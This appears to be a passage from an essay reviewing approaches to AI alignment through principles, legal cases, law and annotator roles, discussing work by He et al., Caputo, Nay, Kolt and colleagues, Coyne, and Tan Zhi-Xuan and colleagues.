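| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
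| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

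For the fourth principle, disagreement fell from the equivalent of one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in every twelve or thirteen conversations.

These are large improvements in consistency, but some of them probably come from weaker requirements. The first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. For example, a recipe for boiled eggs doesn't express opposition to slavery, but it clearly doesn't condone it, so it can comply under every reading of the revised principle. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues accept that revisions can shift a principle's meaning, although their discussion and their list describe the change to the first principle in opposite directions.

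They also acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a principle matches its authors' intentions. For example, judges would agree perfectly on a rule that counted every response as compliant. Because all twelve readings came from one model, the second experiment doesn't show that different models would agree about the new wordings.

### Using cases to explain principles

Rewriting a principle adds words that may need explaining too. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that developers should also attach decided cases to their principles, because in law principles and cases depend on each other. A ban on vehicles in the park gets much of its meaning from examples of what counts as a vehicle. But a judge can't use an example without some idea of which of its features matter.

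Caputo takes the two halves of this argument from different legal theorists. One is Dworkin, whose judge considers first how well an interpretation fits past decisions and then its moral merit. Caputo compares the first step to pretraining and the second to training with a constitution. The comparison is loose, as he recognises, because Dworkin's judge, unlike a model in pretraining, already rejects some interpretations on moral grounds at the first step.

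Cass Sunstein holds that people can often agree on the result of a case, and on a modest principle to explain it, while disagreeing about deeper values. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. He also concedes that any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways, so reasoning by analogy needs some outside standard for which similarities matter.

Researchers have tried building collections of cases for AI systems. In one approach, experts choose a feature that might matter, such as a user's age, and a language model writes versions of a case that differ only in that feature. People then decide each version. An expert has to think of the feature first, as with Bench-Capon's single-condition cases.

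Caputo would let the public help choose what to test. He builds on an Anthropic experiment in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a constitution. In his version, a model would generate difficult cases from the principles people chose, and the same people would decide those cases and explain why. When a case involved several principles, the program would show it to supporters of each. If they all reached the same result, that result would become a fixed point for future decisions.

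This would probably reveal much that a list of principles leaves out, including how people rank the principles when they conflict. It might also have identified the annotators who rejected the maxim in insurance cases. However, when people support a result for different reasons, their agreement doesn't determine what they would want in the next case, as the hypothetical three-judge version of *Riggs* showed. Caputo has not tested the proposal and says experiments are needed. He also recognises that showing every relevant difference might require examples of almost every possible case.

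### Law as a record of shared values

Developers might not need to start a new collection, since legislatures and courts have been making one for centuries. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, argues that AI systems should learn from law because it records values that a society has endorsed through a recognised process. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Nobody can specify in advance what an AI system should do in every situation.
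2. Lawmakers and people who sign contracts face the same problem. They handle it with general standards, such as "reasonable care", and with shared methods for applying them to new situations.
3. Democratic lawmaking is the most widely accepted way to combine the values of people who disagree, and it keeps the results up to date.
4. When people disagree about what the law requires, a court can settle the matter. No comparable body can settle disputes about ethics.

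Nay is interested in law as a source of information, whether or not anyone enforces it against AI systems. He would use a user's preferences to determine what a system should do for that user, and public law to determine what it must not do to others.

Law has two advantages over a preference dataset. Its makers usually had some authority to decide for other people, and they left texts and reasons. Kolt and colleagues describe a wider research programme built on these advantages, which aims to get AI systems to comply with legal rules, adapt methods of legal interpretation to guide the systems' decisions, and use legal relationships as models for their design. For example, the law of agency limits what an employee may do on an employer's behalf, and sometimes obliges the employee to ask for clarification.

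Their example of the second part is a system instructed to "respect privacy". A user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts from public information. Kolt and colleagues would have the system consider similar past decisions and the instruction's purpose. They would test whether its choice is lawful and whether it reached that choice by accepted legal methods. The second test comes closer than counting correct verdicts to checking whether the system has recovered the rationale. But their paper is a survey and research agenda, so it offers little evidence that such training works.

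The most serious objection to Nay is that law can be unjust. Legal systems have authorised slavery and racial discrimination, and Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned AI system must clearly refuse to follow such laws. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through elections. If an AI system may choose which laws to follow, it needs a source of values besides the law, and its discretion could weaken the rule that law applies equally to everyone. International human rights law might supply a standard, but judges disagree about that law too.

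Law also has large gaps. No statute determines whether a chatbot should mention the Eiffel Tower when someone asks for the capital of France, and much of a preference dataset concerns choices like this. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat legal compliance as a minimum. Even where law applies, its text can differ from what people endorse in practice. Most people would accept a driver breaking the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital, and legislatures write many rules assuming that officials will enforce them only some of the time.

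Another question is whose law to use, since even New York and North Carolina disagreed about the widow's dower. An AI company might be in one country, its servers in another, and the user and the people affected in two more. Kolt and colleagues list these locations as possible grounds for choosing a jurisdiction, but leave open who should make the choice. Nay's argument from democratic endorsement is also much weaker in countries where citizens can't vote their lawmakers out.

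There is still a case for using law as evidence despite these objections. But they show that a developer who trains a system on law has to decide which laws count and when something else overrides them, and can't make those decisions from the legal record alone.

### What annotators are there to do

So far, the assumption has been that annotators' choices reveal something a learner should try to find. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the annotators' role, which developers rarely make explicit. He distinguishes three possibilities:

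- **Extension.** Annotators judge as the system's designers would if the designers had time to look at every case.
- **Evidence.** Annotators help to establish a fact. It may be independent of what anyone thinks, such as the correct dose of a drug, or it may be a fact about opinion, such as whether a community finds a word offensive.
- **Authority.** Annotators decide how the system should behave, much as a small legislature would. Their decisions count because of who they are, even if nobody can show that they are correct.

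Coyne's distinction changes what counts as successful inference from a finite dataset, though he doesn't discuss how much such a dataset can reveal. The table lists what seems to follow from the distinction.

| Annotators' role | Disagreement among them | How the dataset can fail | What to do about a new kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Usually error | The model departs from the designers' views | Ask the designers |
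| Give evidence of an independent fact | Usually error | Annotators share a mistake | Check the fact or ask an expert |
| Give evidence of a community's views | Part of the answer | The sample is unrepresentative | Survey the community |
| Exercise authority | A dispute to settle | The group had no standing to decide | Ask the group, or someone it has authorised |

Extension is the easiest aim to achieve with finite data, because the designers can check the model's verdicts and correct them. OpenAI took this approach in its early work on training GPT-3 with human feedback. The researchers tended to turn away prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time, which makes sense if the aim is to copy the researchers' judgment. The main limit is that designers may have no settled view about a case until somebody raises it, just as the lawmakers never thought about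 toy cars.

When annotators' choices are evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on their opinions, adding more annotators can make the majority much more accurate or less accurate. If each annotator has a 60 per cent chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority in a group of five will be right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But if a common misconception reduces each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority in the group of 101 will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and a reward model that predicted those annotators' choices perfectly could still give bad advice about wills.

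Of the three additions, authority differs most from the usual picture of inference. The decision in *Riggs* settled who got the farm, even for people who thought Gray had the better argument. If representative annotators have the authority to choose how a chatbot should handle a political controversy, they can't be mistaken about what their choice was. But their authority covers only the questions put to them. Accurately predicting what they would have chosen doesn't make it their decision, just as accurately forecasting that a legislature would pass a bill doesn't make the bill law. For any other question, the developer needs the annotators' permission to extrapolate or has to ask them.

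Coyne thinks developers often mix these roles in ways that defeat their purpose. For example, a company might recruit annotators to represent the public, then remove those who disagree with its staff. It might also claim public backing for choices it made itself. Constitutions mix roles too, because a company extends its own judgment when it writes the principles, but the model that applies them relies on what words such as "harmful" mean in its pretraining text.

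His remedy is to collect different kinds of judgment separately. A company could use its own preferences for a chatbot's tone, expert evidence for drug doses, surveys for offensiveness, and a representative group for political controversies. This seems sensible, though it would cost more, and someone still has to decide how much each kind of judgment counts when they conflict. Coyne observes that the same three roles apply to that decision, so a legal principle's weight might be the designer's choice, a fact about the community, or a matter only an authorised body can settle.

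### Agreeing on norms instead

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong target. A preference leaves out much of what people mean by a value such as kindness or justice. People may also hold values that can't be compared on a common scale. Someone's preferences can also be consistent but still unacceptable, as Elmer's may have been.

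"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of people's preferences. Everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those norms. An assistant that answers questions about inheritance might have to describe the law accurately and admit when it is unsettled, even if the cousin who poisoned his grandfather would prefer a different answer. On this view, a developer doesn't have to work out everything the cousin or the annotators value. The norm exists because people agreed to it, and they can read it and object.

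This avoids several difficulties with inferring values from choices, but norms also need interpretation. People may agree on a norm because its wording is vague. He et al. note that ambiguous drafting helps legislators reach agreement, since each can support a bill under the reading they prefer. Making the norm more precise might then reveal that its supporters never agreed about the difficult cases.

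Developers are also likely to need comparisons when they train a system to follow the norm. Someone has to judge which responses comply and, when two comply imperfectly, which complies better. Those judgments form another finite preference dataset. It has an important advantage over a dataset that records only which responses people prefer, because a reviewer can check each judgment against a stated norm and overrule it for a reason.

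### Reasons given afterwards

A written reason for a choice may not be the real one. Caputo discusses Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), which upheld compulsory sterilisation by analogy with other things the state could require of people. Sunstein thinks Holmes had already reached this result from a sweeping idea of public welfare, and used the analogies to justify it afterwards. Even Dworkin accepted that a judge's decisions might become "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". Annotators are under less pressure than judges to explain themselves well, so their reasons may be no more reliable.

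How much a false reason matters depends on what the learner is for. If it has to predict a judge's next decision, a false reason will mislead it. If it has to apply the law, the published reason may matter more than the private one, because later courts can hold judges to what they wrote. In the invented inheritance cases, the first court's stated reason covers later heirs even if the judges privately cared only about the money. An annotator's explanation applies to later cases only if the developer makes it apply, for example by testing it on similar conversations and asking her to revise either the explanation or her choices when they conflict.

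More text cannot remove every doubt either. In a passage Caputo quotes, Hart points out that canons of interpretation are general rules about the use of language, so they "cannot, any more than other rules, provide for their own interpretation". A constitution with a guide to reading it is still finite, and the guide will have doubtful cases of its own. A determined reader could usually find an interpretation that fits every existing text and ruling but leaves the next case open, as with Alexander and Kress's exceptions for past mistakes.

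Courts handle this by having someone decide and then publishing the decision for later courts to follow. A developer could do much the same when several AI judges disagree about whether a response complies with a principle. It could refer the conversation to a panel with the authority to settle the question, then add the panel's ruling and reasons to the constitution. The developer could find conversations to refer using the disagreement measure from He and colleagues, but would miss those in which all the judges misread the principle in the same way.
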